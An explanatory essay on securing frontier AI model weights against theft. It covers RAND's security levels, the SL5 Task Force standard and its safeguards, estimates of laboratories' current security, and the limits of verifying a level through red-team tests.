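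Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a RAND report that identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The report also describes an example system for each security level, which a laboratory can compare with its own.

The security levels are better suited to judging secrecy than continuity goals are, because a laboratory fails its level if an attacker gets the weights, even if customers notice nothing. The levels also let an outsider compare the defense with the likely thief. If a laboratory says its newest model is at SL3 and a foreign intelligence service wants that model, the service can probably get it.

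A security level for weights doesn't cover algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient, which are also worth stealing. A later RAND report sets out five separate levels for these insights and lists 44 ways of attacking them. Thiergart considers them harder to protect than weights because an important idea may take only a couple of lines of code. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of a terabyte for years would not delay the theft of a few lines.

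RAND describes the later framework as descriptive, meaning that it sets out what a level would require but not which level to reach. The laboratory or its government makes that choice. An official who reads "we meet SL3" should therefore also ask why SL3 is enough for the model.

### Toward a standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, which it describes as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A laboratory that promised certainty at this level would be claiming more than the standard does.

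The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay, a selection of safeguards from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. It contains 43 safeguards in 10 families. Engineers who use NIST's resiliency framework draw on the same catalogue, so a laboratory could use one set of safeguards for both secrecy and continuity, as long as it tests them for both.

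Several requirements in the SL5 Task Force's *security architecture* address theft directly:

- The equipment at the boundary of the Weight Enclave, the protected area that holds the weights, physically limits bandwidth, so that the weights can't leave even if other defenses fail.
- Each enclave stays within a single facility. Transfers between enclaves that are too large for the limit go on encrypted physical media.
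- Links between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.
- Buildings follow parts of the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms, which cover physical access and stray electronic signals.

The physical limit on bandwidth is especially useful to an auditor because hardware capacity is easier to check than a software limit and harder to change unnoticed. A software limit can change the day after an inspection, and an intruder with enough control can raise it.

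The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026 and updated it in June. It wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and it aims for that level of security by 2028 or 2029. These dates are consistent with RAND's 2024 estimate that adequate measures might take about five years.

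This first version focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce, which a laboratory has to plan years ahead. A laboratory that meets this version has therefore started on SL5 but may not have reached it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a company could keep offering a model to customers at SL5. A laboratory that claims to have reached SL5 while selling the same model over the internet would need unusually strong evidence.

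In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources of their own. If he is right, any stated security level also needs a date. Ten professionals with a million dollars and the AI tools of 2026 can do more than the same team could when RAND defined SL3, so defenses that once met that level may no longer meet it.

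### The level that laboratories have reached

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others were at a much lower level.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, meaning they can disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. It also mentions a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but the incident is a good reason to count contractors among those with access.

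Anthropic's statements are roughly consistent with this estimate. The company describes its ASL-3 safeguards as protection against non-state thieves, which places them near SL3. Amodei's decision to delay the next model partly to improve security also suggests he did not think the existing protection was good enough for it.

Both outside estimates are informal, and an industry average is weak evidence about any one company. If they are about right, the typical laboratory's security rose by at most one level in a year when its models became much more valuable to steal. An official should assume that a leading state could take the weights of a typical frontier model, and should ask for evidence from any laboratory that says otherwise.

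### How far anyone can verify a level

Critics can object that a security level is hard to verify. A laboratory can switch off its service and time the recovery to show that it takes 40 minutes, but it can't test as directly whether a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal its weights.

Testing is feasible for the lower levels. A laboratory could hire ten experienced professionals to attack it for several months, which is roughly the attack that defines SL3, and this would cost little compared with training a frontier model. An SL4 test is harder because a state can use powers that no contractor has, such as intercepting communications. Nobody can stage a realistic SL5 test, which would take 1,000 people several years.

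Even a long run of failed attacks doesn't prove a claim that the weights are secure. If ten independent red teams all fail to take the weights, the true chance of success per attempt could still be 26%, because attacks with that success rate fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. But one successful theft by a red team is enough to refute the claim. An auditor can therefore reject a false claim with more confidence than they can confirm a true one, and should say so in the report.

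A related objection is that the higher levels promise something impossible, because no defense will stop a determined state. This is probably true of any laboratory that stays connected to the internet today, but states have limited numbers of skilled people. If stealing a model takes 1,000 specialists instead of 100, fewer states can attempt it, and those that can must give up other operations to do so. Thiergart similarly argues that better security would make attacks much more expensive even if it arrived late.

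Resiliency claims are hard to verify, which is a reason to ask for narrower ones. An auditor cannot check a statement like "Our systems are cyber resilient." A laboratory could instead report that on 1 December it had 40 readable copies of its newest model, which 20 people could access. It could also report that a ten-person red team spent three months trying to take the weights and got 2 gigabytes of a dummy file out before staff stopped it, and that the laboratory had not tested its defenses against a state.
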